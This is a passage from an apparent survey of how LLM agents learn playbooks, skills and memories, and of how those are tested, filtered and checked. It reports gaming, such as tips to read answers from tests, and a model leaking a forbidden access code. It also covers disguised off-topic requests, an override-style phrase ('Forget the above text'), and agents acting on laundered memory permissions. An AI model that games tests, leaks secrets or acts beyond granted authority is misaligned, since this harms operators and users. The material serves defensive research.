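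Measuring blocks matters more when most of a playbook is bad. Qwen3.8-27B scored 31.2 with the first playbook it wrote using pass/fail feedback, compared with 78.4 with no playbook. Blocks with positive estimates made up only 8% of that playbook's text, and with those alone the model scored 81.0. Measuring blocks also helps with long playbooks. In nine settings where ACE made up to ten passes over the training tasks, the full method averaged 3.1 points more than choosing among whole playbooks. In a pilot, pooling the lessons of all three playbooks and selecting from the pool did worse than choosing one whole playbook, perhaps because some lessons are useful only together.

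With ACE, the full method never scored more than 0.8 points below the baseline without a playbook, but with Dynamic Cheatsheet it scored 7.1 points below it in one AppWorld setting. AppWorld's practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark than its test tasks. When Pham and colleagues instead used half of the test tasks for selection and the other half for scoring, the settings that had fallen short came close to the baseline or matched it.

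### Harm that the success score misses

Randomized Block Curation keeps whatever raises the score, so it can't detect a lesson that breaks a rule the score doesn't cover. With a scoring program as tolerant as Han and Kim's, a block containing "work through the evidence first" would probably get a positive estimate and stay, even if the operator required bare JSON. Likewise, if every practice question has an answer, the score won't reflect the harm in a lesson to always give a concrete answer.

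An average can also hide rare damage. Suppose a lesson raises success by 2 points on 99 tasks out of 100, but on the last task it makes the agent delete a user's original files, turning a certain success into a certain failure. The average effect is $0.99 \times 2 - 0.01 \times 100 \approx 1$ point, so the block passes. The deletion counts as just one more failed task in the score, although losing the files would be worse for the user than an ordinary failure.

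If a program can check a requirement, a developer can use the same practice runs to measure a block's effect on it. Pham and colleagues did this for one requirement when they compared how often the agent gave unwanted answers with and without each block. A developer could also drop any block that raises the rate of violations, even if it raises success too, but Pham and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

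The practice score also has to be reliable. On AppWorld, the researchers replaced the real result with a model's judgement of whether the agent had reached its goal. They tried several prompts and a different model as the judge, but every resulting selection failed in the two Qwen settings with pass/fail feedback. An operator would therefore first have to build practice tasks with known correct results.

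### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Guidance that helps on practice tasks may not help on new ones. In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested this with five methods that rewrite a skill after each round of practice, plus a skill that a model writes once. Their six benchmarks included spreadsheet editing, bug fixing and medical questions. Every method used the same model, agent and division of tasks. The test tasks stayed locked until the method had chosen its final skill, which could not change after that.

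They measured each gain against the same agent without a skill, on the same set of tasks:

$$\text{retention} = \left(\text{test score} - \text{test score without a skill}\right) - \left(\text{training score} - \text{training score without a skill}\right)$$

The subtraction is necessary because test tasks can be harder. On the spreadsheet benchmark, the agent without a skill scored 15 points lower on the test tasks than on the training tasks.

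Testing six methods on six benchmarks gave 36 results, and in 21 of them the skill improved the training score. Five of those 21 kept the whole gain on the test tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Retention among these 21 ranged from +3.4 to −15.0 points. Across all 36 results, ten test scores were below those of the agent without a skill. The test sets had only 17 to 40 tasks, so a single task moved a score by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and some of the partial losses may be chance.

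Two edits from one run show how a skill's scope can widen during practice. An early edit added general checks, such as confirming that all required files exist. It raised the training score by 2.5 points and the test score by 10. A later edit said to create summary files for every task, where the skill had previously said to create them when required. This edit raised the training score by 5 points but lowered the test score by 5, so it looked like the better of the two on training scores alone.

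Piao and colleagues also propose a method of their own, Generalizable Skill Optimization. It stores only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, a model follows the guide to write a fresh skill and discards it afterwards, so a file name or column heading from one task can't reach the next. An edit to the guide has to pass a test on validation tasks. If $R$ is the set of tasks that the edit fixes and $B$ the set that it breaks, the method accepts the edit only if

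$$|R| - 2|B| > 0$$

An edit is accepted if it fixes five tasks and breaks two, but not if it fixes five and breaks three. The method had the highest test score on all six benchmarks, 4.3 to 22.5 points above the best alternative. However, only its agent checked its output and could retry once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the acceptance rule or the discarded skills contributed.

A held-out test evaluates only the frozen version of a playbook. If the assistant keeps adding lessons after deployment, the result is weak evidence about the playbook it has a month later. Pham and colleagues likewise studied only playbooks that had stopped growing.

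### Judging a lesson by its text

If a model could spot a bad lesson by reading it, this would take much less computation than running tasks. Piao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate skills from their text alone. This worked fairly well for finished skills, and the higher-rated skill also had the higher test score in 108 of 126 pairs. The model did badly at predicting the effects of 45 single edits, which is the kind of judgement a system needs if it reviews lessons one at a time as they are written. The correlation between predicted and actual effect was 0.39 on the spreadsheet benchmark and about zero on a benchmark of biomedical programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that both the general checks and the mandatory summary files would do harm.

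A reviewer might do better with explicit rules about what to reject. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Timely Guidance Before Skill Retrieval*, describe TipsWarm, which extracts short "warm tips" from an agent's skills and inserts up to four of them at every turn. Before a tip can join the pool, which holds at most 12, a model reads it and decides whether it would help on unseen tasks. The instructions for this model list several kinds of tip to reject:

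- tips that prescribe how every task must end, such as always calling `complete_task` or always giving a short answer
- tips that prescribe a ritual, such as checking the documentation before every call
- tips that depend on the details of one earlier task, such as its installation steps
- tips that tell the agent to use a bundled solution or read the correct answers from the tests

When the pool is full, a second set of instructions sets the criteria for removing tips. These instructions repeat the rule about endings but allow warnings against a bad ending, because such warnings rule something out without prescribing one ending for every task. They also exclude tips that mainly help to replay a known task.

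These rules fit the failures described earlier well. The `complete_task` lesson prescribes how every task must end, and the "N/A" lesson in *Hippo* repeats the answer to a known question. Unlike Randomized Block Curation, the filter needs no practice tasks and can reject a lesson before it is used in any task.

The evidence for the filter itself is limited, though. The agent with TipsWarm succeeded on 71.0% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 66.1% for the same agent with its ordinary skills. On SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, the success rates were 84.1% and 82.3%, and on ALFWorld the gain was about one point. Liang and colleagues tested versions without the matching of tips to tasks and without the records of past usefulness, but they didn't test a version without the filter or an agent without any skills.

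The filter also makes mistakes. After one AppWorld run, the pool contained the tip "Always call show_api_doc before use", although the instructions give almost the same tip as an example to reject. The ALFWorld pool contained a tip to reply with only the command. That is correct in ALFWorld, which expects a command, but an operator who requires JSON would have to keep the tip out of the prompt.

TipsWarm has a model label each inserted tip after use as helpful, harmful or irrelevant, and tells it never to call a tip helpful if the task failed. This is stricter than ACE's tagging, but the model still can't compare the run with one that lacked the tip. In the ALFWorld pool, five of the eight tips had identical counts (84 helpful, none harmful and 32 irrelevant), so the labels didn't distinguish between those five.

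### Checking every rewrite of a skill

Some agents revise a skill after every task, based on that one attempt. *EvoGuard* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 such rewrites on ALFWorld and scored each on separate tasks of the same kind. Half improved on the version they came from, but 42.2% were worse, so an agent that adopts every rewrite is almost as likely to make a skill worse as to improve it. Even when the researchers trained a generator to write better skills, 40.0% of its 900 rewrites scored below the earlier version.

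Testing each rewrite of a skill on held-out tasks would take far more work than the task that prompted the rewrite. Wang and colleagues instead do the testing once, before deployment. They score a large pool of skills, pair those with clearly different scores, and train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the better skill in each pair from their text. After each task in deployment, this selector compares the current skill with the rewrite, without receiving the latest task or its result, and the agent keeps the version the selector picks.

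In deployment, the selector mainly needs to compare a skill with its own rewrite. It picked the better version 58.1% of the time before training and 86.3% afterwards. The low initial score agrees with Piao and colleagues' finding that an untrained judge is bad at assessing single edits, and the improvement suggests that training on measured results can make a model better at it.

| Benchmark | No skill | Every rewrite adopted | EvoGuard |
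|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 36.7% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 10.2% | 9.4% | 15.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.1% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The ALFWorld row averages over agents built on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. EvoGuard accepted only about 43% of the rewrites there.

Even with the selector, a skill can be worse than none. On unseen ALFWorld tasks that involve heating an object, an agent built on the larger Qwen3-32B succeeded 50.7% of the time without a skill and 33.3% with EvoGuard. Each kind of task starts with an empty skill, but once a rewrite replaces it, the selector chooses only between the current version and the next one. Randomized Block Curation avoids this problem by including "no playbook" among the options in the final choice, and EvoGuard could presumably do the same.

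EvoGuard also checks the format of every rewritten skill file, which must have the right name, a description and four non-empty sections. This check does not cover the answers that the agent will produce, so a skill that specifies the wrong output format can pass. The selector might not reject such a skill either, since its training labels come from task success.

### Withdrawing memories that are out of date

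Guidance can also be correct when it is tested and become wrong later, for example when a user changes a preference or a tool stops accepting a type of file. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, describe a memory system that withdraws such entries. It stores each memory under a key, which identifies what the memory is about, together with a value, which is the current claim. New evidence with the same key either supports the value or conflicts with it. After $s$ supporting and $f$ conflicting observations, the estimated chance that the memory is still valid is

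$$q = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA withdraws a memory if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. The second condition matters most for established memories, because after 20 supporting observations it would take 49 conflicting ones to bring $q$ below 0.3. Withdrawn memories go into an archive, where developers can inspect them and the system can restore them.

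Zhou and colleagues tested TEPA on sequences of 160 tasks in four phases. In the third phase, the previously correct choice becomes wrong. The success rates in that phase were:

| Test | No memory | Every memory kept | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated choice of tools | 30.9% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Choice of tools for real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | 87.2% |

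The last row used a stricter version, TEPA-Full, which tries out a new memory on three tasks before activating it.

In the first two tests, outdated memories made the agent somewhat worse than no memory, and TEPA made it far better. The third test is less favourable. Without memory, the agent already chose the right preference most of the time. Over all four phases, TEPA-Full scored 91.0%, only 0.2 points more than no memory, a difference well within chance. Withdrawing old preferences thus removed the harm that memory had caused, but memory still brought no measurable benefit. (The paper also compares a system that overwrites old values, at 68.6%, with no memory at 83.7%. The first figure covers all phases and the second only the reversal. Over all phases, no memory scored about 90.8%, so the overwriting system was further behind than the comparison suggests.)

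Fixed programs made the decisions in all three tests, so the results show that the bookkeeping works, but not how a language model reacts to the memories that remain. In a fourth test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. TEPA scored 89.0%, the same as replacing each fact with its newest version, and keeping every fact scored 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues do not report a score without memory for that test.

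TEPA detects outdated memories from failures, so some harm occurs before it can correct them. A success rate of 95% over the 40 tasks of the reversal phase means about two failures. A failure does little harm if the agent opens a file with the wrong tool, but much more if it deletes something.

The system also depends on its keys. When the experimenters corrupted 20% of them, success in the simulated reversal fell from 95.0% to 77.7%. The system would treat a note telling the model to explain its reasoning as conflicting with a requirement for bare JSON only if a developer had put both under one key, such as the form of the output. Even then, the note may still be right for the job it came from. Withdrawing it everywhere would also remove it from that job, unless the key records which job the note belongs to.

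## How can format and scope be checked independently of the guidance?

Testing lessons before use can't cover every later task, so some bad guidance will still reach the prompt. A system can limit the damage by checking the result. The most independent checks use ordinary code, which never processes the guidance. Others use a second model call, and their independence depends on the text that call receives.

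### What a format check guarantees

A parser rejects output that isn't valid JSON, though stricter parsers reject more, as in Han and Kim's study. A schema validator then checks the parsed object against a schema, which describes the permitted keys and types. For the bridge question, the schema would require exactly one key, `answer`, with a string value.

Constrained decoding prevents format errors while the model is writing. At each step, the model gives every possible next token $t$ a probability $p(t)$. The software works out the set $V$ of tokens that keep the output valid, and draws from

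$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in V} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in V, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON, the right field types and all required fields. Anthropic also warns, in a passage PhyseaWiki quotes, that the output may not match the schema if the model refuses or runs out of tokens. A developer still needs a parser, especially with an output limit as low as Han and Kim's 200 tokens.

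These tools check only form, so `{"answer": "The county engineer"}` passes all of them. Guidance such as "explain the reasoning" can still affect the output under constrained decoding, because the model can put its explanation inside the string. A maximum string length would catch most such cases.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) measured the gap between valid and correct output for agents that take orders. With a schema enforced, all three of these models produced valid objects every time:

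| Model | Valid objects | Correct orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B-fast | 100% | 81.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 2.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, enforcement raised validity from 68.7%, but the gain in correct orders was not statistically significant. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best one filled in only 83.0% of values correctly from text and 23.7% from audio. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) reports that enforcing a schema on small models turns some format errors into valid objects with wrong answers. Retrying after a parsing error doesn't help with these objects, because they parse successfully. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) therefore recommends reporting validity and correctness separately.

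A schema also can't express most policies. In an example from *Prompt Less, Smile More* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira et al., 2025), a program sends revision requests to either a planning agent or a writing agent. A request to rewrite a text for infrastructure engineers changes the audience, so the policy requires the planner, but either choice satisfies the schema. In one of the paper's test applications, adding four written rules about routing raised success from 21.9% to 85.6%. A scope check likewise needs a written rule to compare the output with.

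### What a strict format costs

Forcing a format can lower accuracy, but the studies disagree about how much and why. *The Format Tax* (2026) found losses in most tests of open-weight models, with or without constrained decoding, while recent closed models seemed to lose little or no accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. Asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 points, while enforcing the grammar lost anywhere from almost no answers to a quarter of them. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) attributes the loss to models working near the limit of their ability, and *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found a very large loss in a large model.

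| Model | What changed | Accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Grammar enforced, JSON already requested | −1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Grammar enforced, JSON already requested | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Grammar enforced, JSON already requested | −25.3 |
| Hermes-4-405B | Grammar enforced instead of plain JSON | −57.5 |
| Claude Haiku | JSON instead of equally detailed prose instructions | −28.2 |
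| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | JSON instead of free text | About 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | JSON on competition mathematics | −5.3 |

The Hermes result is hard to explain by ability alone. In the same benchmark, enforcement raised another model's score from 0% with plain JSON to 75%.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports that constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding when the prompt asked for the same format that the grammar allowed. It argues that masking removes only invalid outputs in this case, so it shouldn't do harm. This may be compatible with the studies that found a loss, if much of that loss comes from a mismatch between prompt and format. A model that would normally reason first gives most of its probability to tokens that a bare-answer grammar forbids, so it has to answer before it has worked the answer out.

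Both *The Format Tax* and *Constrained Decoding* support letting the model reason before the format applies. *The Format Tax* found that extended thinking, or a second call that reformats a free-form answer, recovers most of the accuracy lost to formatting. An operator who needs bare JSON can therefore probably keep most of the benefit that Han and Kim's optimizers got from reasoning preambles. The operator should still measure the loss on the model in use, because it varies so much between models.

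### Monitoring for conflicts

A correct format doesn't show that the model followed the right instruction. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, studied where this goes wrong in reasoning models, which write out a reasoning trace before they answer. They separate three failures:

- Identification: the trace omits or misstates a relevant instruction.
- Resolution: the trace includes the instructions but misses the conflict or picks the wrong winner.
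- Realization: the trace reaches the right decision, but the response doesn't follow it.

In one realization failure, the system prompt contained an access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system instructions. The model wrote in its trace that the response must not contain the access code, then included it in the pseudocode.

To diagnose failures, Kariyappa and Suh used test cases from IHEval in which a later user message conflicts with a system instruction. They inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the instruction and the message. Of the conflicts, 541 were about rules such as format and word count, and 1,860 were about safety. A program graded each response. If the model had broken the system instruction, a judge model compared the trace with the known conflict and recorded the first stage that failed. These labels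 are approximate because a trace isn't a complete record of how a model reached its answer.

In tests of Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failures generally increased with the distance between the two instructions. On the format-type rules, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly failed at resolution when the instructions were adjacent, but increasingly failed to identify the system instruction as more text separated them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's safety failures were mostly at realization. A single remedy is therefore unlikely to suit every model.

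Models were much better at detecting a conflict than at acting on it. In a test with Gemma, the system prompt required English and the user asked for French. Compliance fell from 61.7% with one inserted exchange to 0% with eight. When asked in a separate prompt only whether there was a conflict or whether the response had broken a rule, the same model was almost always right.

The input monitor runs alongside the main response and checks whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. If it does, the system discards the response in progress, adds a warning that describes the conflict, and starts again. The output monitor, the only one of the two that can catch realization failures, checks the completed draft for violations and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

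Kariyappa and Suh tested both monitors on Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On the format-type rules, the output monitor reduced non-compliance by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. A generic warning to follow the hierarchy, placed after the conflicting message, also reduced non-compliance sharply, though less than the input monitor did. The warning was less reliable on safety conflicts, where it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse. Against an attacker who kept revising the request, the best monitor cut GPT-5.3's failures by only 45%.

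The monitors missed some conflicts and raised some false alarms on compatible requests:

| Model and type of conflict | Input monitor: detected | Input monitor: false alarms | Output monitor: detected | Output monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B-IT, rules | 99.6% | 0.2% | 97.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rules | 98.2% | 12.2% | 88.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.3, rules | 99.4% | 2.4% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
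| Gemma-4-31B-IT, safety | 96.1% | 0.1% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, safety | 79.3% | 0.4% | 73.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.3, safety | 93.0% | 0.1% | 90.9% | 0.0% |

The output monitor's columns show whether it detected the conflict in the request, not whether it judged the draft correctly. On compatible requests, Gemma's success rate fell by at most about half a point with either monitor. But Gemma raised almost no false alarms, so this doesn't show how much Claude Sonnet 4.6's much higher false-alarm rates would lower success. On requests without a conflict, the input monitor raised Gemma's median response time from 46.8 to 54.8 seconds (17%), and the output monitor raised it to 69.4 seconds (48%). A detected conflict adds the time for a new response or a rewrite.

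Both monitors use the same model as the main response and receive its whole context, including the instruction that caused the conflict. If the system prompt contains learned guidance, the monitors would give it the same priority as the operator's format line. The output monitor might then flag a correct bare JSON answer for not explaining its reasoning. A developer using these monitors would have to mark the guidance as lower priority in the monitoring prompt or leave it out.

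### Is the request in the permitted domain?

Some scope checks decide whether an assistant should take a request at all. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, define this as a function of the query $q$, with $D$ as the set of permitted queries and $\bot$ as a refusal:

$$f(q) = \begin{cases} \text{a useful response} & \text{if } q \in D \\ \bot & \text{if } q \notin D \end{cases}$$

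They compared a system prompt that states the permitted tasks with several methods that need training. One is a probe on the model's activations, which accepts or rejects a request before the model answers. Another, Circuit Breakers, trains the model so that forbidden requests disrupt its internal representations. With Mistral-7B and six permitted kinds of task, including summarization and sentiment analysis, the refusal rates were:

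| Method | Permitted requests | Forbidden, of kinds used in training | Forbidden, of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The probe was best at refusing unfamiliar requests, but it also refused nearly a fifth of legitimate ones. When the permitted tasks were mathematics and programming, it refused 93% of unfamiliar forbidden requests and only 4% of legitimate ones. These results come from small, older models.

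An off-topic request can also be disguised as a permitted one. *OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) gave models 21 narrow roles, such as scheduling medical appointments, and used another model to rewrite off-topic questions so they sounded relevant. For example, an exercise about fractions became part of a compliance audit. Llama-3.3-70B refused 69.7% of plain off-topic questions but only 4.2% of disguised ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 98.4% and 63.4%, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95% of both.

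Lei and colleagues tested two instructions placed after the user's question. The first was "Forget the above text and focus on the system prompt". It raised Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate on disguised questions to 85.4%, and the model still accepted 98.3% of legitimate ones. But with the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 96.7% to 56.6%. The second instruction was to restate the question in minimal form before responding. It raised GPT-5's refusal rate on disguised questions to 74.5%, with almost no drop in its acceptance of legitimate ones.

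These methods are of limited use against learned guidance because they check the request. The question about the bridge's designer is about the passage, so a domain classifier should accept it. The answer goes out of scope only after the note has influenced the model, so the check has to be applied to the answer or the action.

### Checking a procedure as it happens

Some policies specify an order of steps, such as confirming a change before making it. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks these steps with a separate verifier. Before deployment, a pipeline of model calls converts the written policy into a graph whose nodes are required steps, decisions or permitted changes. The researchers checked the graphs against the policy but didn't edit them.

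Each time the user sends a message, the verifier goes through the graph from the last recorded position, stops at the first incomplete step, and gives the agent its next instruction. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, and consent counts only if the user gave it in a message. If the agent tries to change an account before the graph permits it, the software blocks the first attempt and runs the verifier again.

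Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four attempts rose from an average of 42% to 62%. On telecom tasks, which involve long sequences of diagnosis and repair, it rose from 19% to 61%. The improvement for the shop was small and not statistically significant.

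They also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. The shop and telecom figures here come from smaller test sets of 40 tasks each:

| Success in all four attempts | Agent alone | Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | Verifier with the written policy | Verifier with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Telecom | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |

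Giving the agent the graph without a verifier helped little and made the shop agent much worse. This is good evidence for checking from outside the agent whether it follows a policy, instead of adding more text to its prompt. A separate audit of the telecom runs found that the agent got both the result and the order of the steps right in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide and 17.5% without it.

None of these agents had a playbook, but the design should suit learned guidance. As long as the verifier doesn't see the notes, a note that users dislike confirmation steps can't count as consent. Enforcement is weak, though, because after blocking one attempt, the software lets further attempts through until the user's next message. An agent that immediately repeats the forbidden change will therefore succeed. The agent also continues without the verifier if it fails. The verifier costs about $0.40 per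 conversation.

### Limiting edits to the prompt

When software rewrites the prompt itself, a developer can limit how much it changes. Shim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *POaaS*, describe a system that edits each user prompt before it reaches a small model. Three components can correct typing errors, rephrase unclear text or add a few background facts. First, though, the system scores the prompt's quality from 0 to 1, and it leaves the prompt unchanged if the score is above 0.75 and there are few typing errors. For an original prompt $x$ and an edited version $x'$, it enforces

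$$1 - \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \le \delta, \qquad \frac{\mathrm{length}(x')}{\mathrm{length}(x)} \le 2.4$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar the wording is and $\delta$ is the largest permitted change. Further checks reject edits that lose names, numbers or quotations. If no edit passes, the original prompt goes to the model.

POaaS raised average accuracy from 63.7% to 66.0% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and from 70.1% to 71.5% with an 8-billion-parameter one, adding about 48 tokens per prompt. Three prompt optimizers lowered accuracy on the same tests and added thousands of tokens. The small model also had to write the optimized prompts, so the result is weak evidence about optimizers like GEPA that use a stronger model to write them.

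The limits wouldn't protect an answer format by themselves. Adding "and explain your reasoning" to a long prompt is a small change in wording, but it breaks a requirement for bare JSON. The component that adds facts would also conflict with the rule to use only the supplied passage, and removing that component cuts the smaller model's gain on clean prompts from 2.3 points to 0.5. For the JSON example, it would be safer to prevent edits to the task lines, allow only spelling corrections to the question, and keep the option to change nothing, which is the most useful part.

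### The JSON example in sequence

The following sequence combines these parts. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fixed task block. The operator's three lines go into every prompt word for word, and no optimizer or lesson writer can edit them.
2. Separate guidance. The stored note goes into its own block, inside the wrapper that ranks it below the task lines.
3. Draft. The model reasons in a separate channel, then writes its answer.
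4. Format check. Code parses the whole output and requires one key, `answer`, with a string of at most 20 words.
5. Scope check. A second model call receives the task lines, the passage, the question and the answer, but neither the notes nor the first call's reasoning, which might repeat them. It has to quote the sentence that supports the answer or report that there is none. Code confirms that the quotation is in the passage. If the answer is UNANSWERABLE, the call looks for a sentence that settles the question.
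6. Retry without guidance. If either check fails, the system starts a new call with the task lines, passage and question only. The new answer goes through the same checks, and a second failure goes to a person.

For the question of who designed the bridge, four possible drafts would fare as follows:

| Draft | Format check | Scope check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"answer": "The county engineer"}` | Passes | Fails: no sentence names a designer | Retry |
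| An explanation followed by a JSON object | Fails | Not run | Retry |
| `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE, as no designer is named"}` | Passes | Fails: line 3 requires that word alone | Retry |
| `{"answer": "UNANSWERABLE"}` | Passes | Passes | Returned |

Without the note, the retry has a good chance of returning UNANSWERABLE, though a model can also guess without being told to.

If the scope checker saw the notes, "always give a concrete answer" could influence it as it influenced the draft. Withholding the notes avoids this, but the checker may then reject a correct answer that depends on one of them, such as a note that correctly explains an abbreviation in the passage. None of these studies compares a checker that receives the notes with one that doesn't. If the same model writes and checks the draft, withholding the notes also doesn't prevent mistakes that come from elsewhere, such as a habit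 of guessing.

Whether the scope check is worthwhile depends on how often it is wrong. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are correct, $a$ the share of correct drafts that it rejects, and $m$ the share of wrong drafts that it misses. Let $u$ be the chance that a retry is correct after a correct draft, and $v$ the chance after a wrong one. If the system returns whatever the retry produces, accuracy changes by

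$$(1-p)(1-m)\,v - p\,a\,(1-u)$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of drafts are correct, and that the check rejects 12% of correct drafts and misses 10% of wrong ones. If retries are correct 90% of the time after a correct draft and 30% of the time after a wrong one, accuracy rises by about 4 points. The check stops helping if $v$, the chance that a retry corrects a wrong draft, is close to zero. This happens when the errors come from the model or the passage, not from the notes.

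When an agent takes actions, the scope check has to come before each one that can't be undone, because a retry can't restore a deleted photo the way it can replace a wrong answer.

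## When should learned guidance change what the assistant does?

The checks so far treat the task prompt as correct. It usually is, but an operator's instruction can go out of date, and a lesson from recent jobs may contain the correction. There are three main positions on what the assistant should do then: keep guidance strictly subordinate to the task, let guidance override the task under certain conditions, or follow the task and report the conflict.

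### Three positions

Under strict subordination, guidance applies only where the task prompt leaves a choice open. The main advantage is predictability, because if the assistant does something unwanted, the prompt either required it or left it open, and the operator can fix either case by editing a line. Another reason for the rule is that the assistant can't easily recognise the rare lesson that should override the prompt. In Chen, Bai and Yuille's shopping task, a correct warning about a broken form would have had the same wording as the false one. The rule is weaker on what counts as open, because guidance can do a lot of harm there, as the tool-drift results show. An outdated instruction in the prompt will also keep causing failures until somebody notices.

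Under conditional authority, the weight of a note depends on who originated it, how recent it is and what evidence supports it. Some notes record a person's own decision, and it would be odd to ignore that decision only because it came through memory. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) argues against any fixed ranking between a user's stored preferences and a developer's skill files. Always following the skill file makes an agent too rigid to use the workarounds that made it worth having, while always following memory may lead it to break a compliance rule or a live system because the user once did things differently. Conditional authority is difficult to apply because the model that judges a note's origin, age and evidence is often the same model the note is influencing.

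Under disclosure, the assistant follows the task but reports any conflict with the learned guidance, or asks before it continues. It only has to notice the conflict, not decide which text is right. The person who can change the prompt then learns that it may need changing. This works only if somebody reads the reports, and people soon stop reading them if most are trivial.

### Whose authority does a stored note carry?

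| Origin | Invented example | Who made the decision | What the note can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference the user stated | "Show prices in euros" | The user | Settle matters that are the user's to decide |
| Rule the operator approved | "Confirm before changing a booking" | The operator | Bind the assistant within the approved scope |
| Pattern the system inferred | "This user seems to like short answers" | Nobody | Suggest a default or a question |
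| Lesson the system wrote for itself | "The old order service no longer responds" | Nobody | Suggest a method or something to check |

The first two kinds of note record a decision by someone entitled to make it, so they can carry that person's authority into a later job. The other two record a model's conclusion, which doesn't give the assistant permission to act even if it is accurate. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar tool, which can establish that a time slot is free without establishing that the user wants to book it. Saving the conclusion doesn't change this, because nobody decides anything when software stores it. Otherwise, a system could turn its own suggestions into instructions by saving them.

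Memory systems often accidentally give a claim more authority than its source had. Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of conversations to test this. In one conversation of each pair, the user states something. In the other, the same content comes from a source that can't authorize its later use, such as an assistant suggestion the user never accepted. They tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some memories from the second conversation implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of the claims. On average, the error occurred in 17.8% of cases.

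The researchers then gave models memories with the source removed, followed by a request that depended on them. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where it was forbidden and 49.4% of cases where it was required, so they couldn't tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's text lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 40.5%. A separate authority label lowered it to 5.8%, and using both lowered it to 2.7%. In a full pipeline where a model identified each memory's source, labels cut forbidden actions from 59 of 350 to none, while success on permitted actions stayed at about 40%. Developers should store a note's origin in its own field rather than rely on a phrase in the text.

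*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts the safeguard of ranking a claim no higher than its lowest-ranked source, unless there is a recorded approval for the same user, target, level of risk and scope. It gives the words "user-confirmed" no effect without a matching record. A lesson can therefore gain authority legitimately if the operator reads and approves it, which makes it an operator's rule. Repetition isn't a substitute for approval. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) doesn't count earlier memories as independent evidence for a claim drawn from the same history, so ten notes about one conversation still count as one source.

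A memory system can broaden a permission that someone really gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) gives an example in which an approver lets a buyer order lunches and coffee from a vendor, then narrows this to lunches. Later, a purchasing record with no authority lists the vendor under "lunches and reception refreshments". The memory writer merges that category into the permission, so an order for refreshments looks approved. When models updated structured memories step by step, they created false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests, and agents acted on those permissions 99.0% of the time. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three blocks of events cut unauthorized actions from an average of 27.7% to 4.3%. A system should therefore keep the original approval available to consult, not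 only a summary of it.

A note may no longer apply even if its origin is correct. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which remains authentic after somebody cancels the booking. An operator's instruction can also be authentic but no longer apply.

### When should a memory influence the answer?

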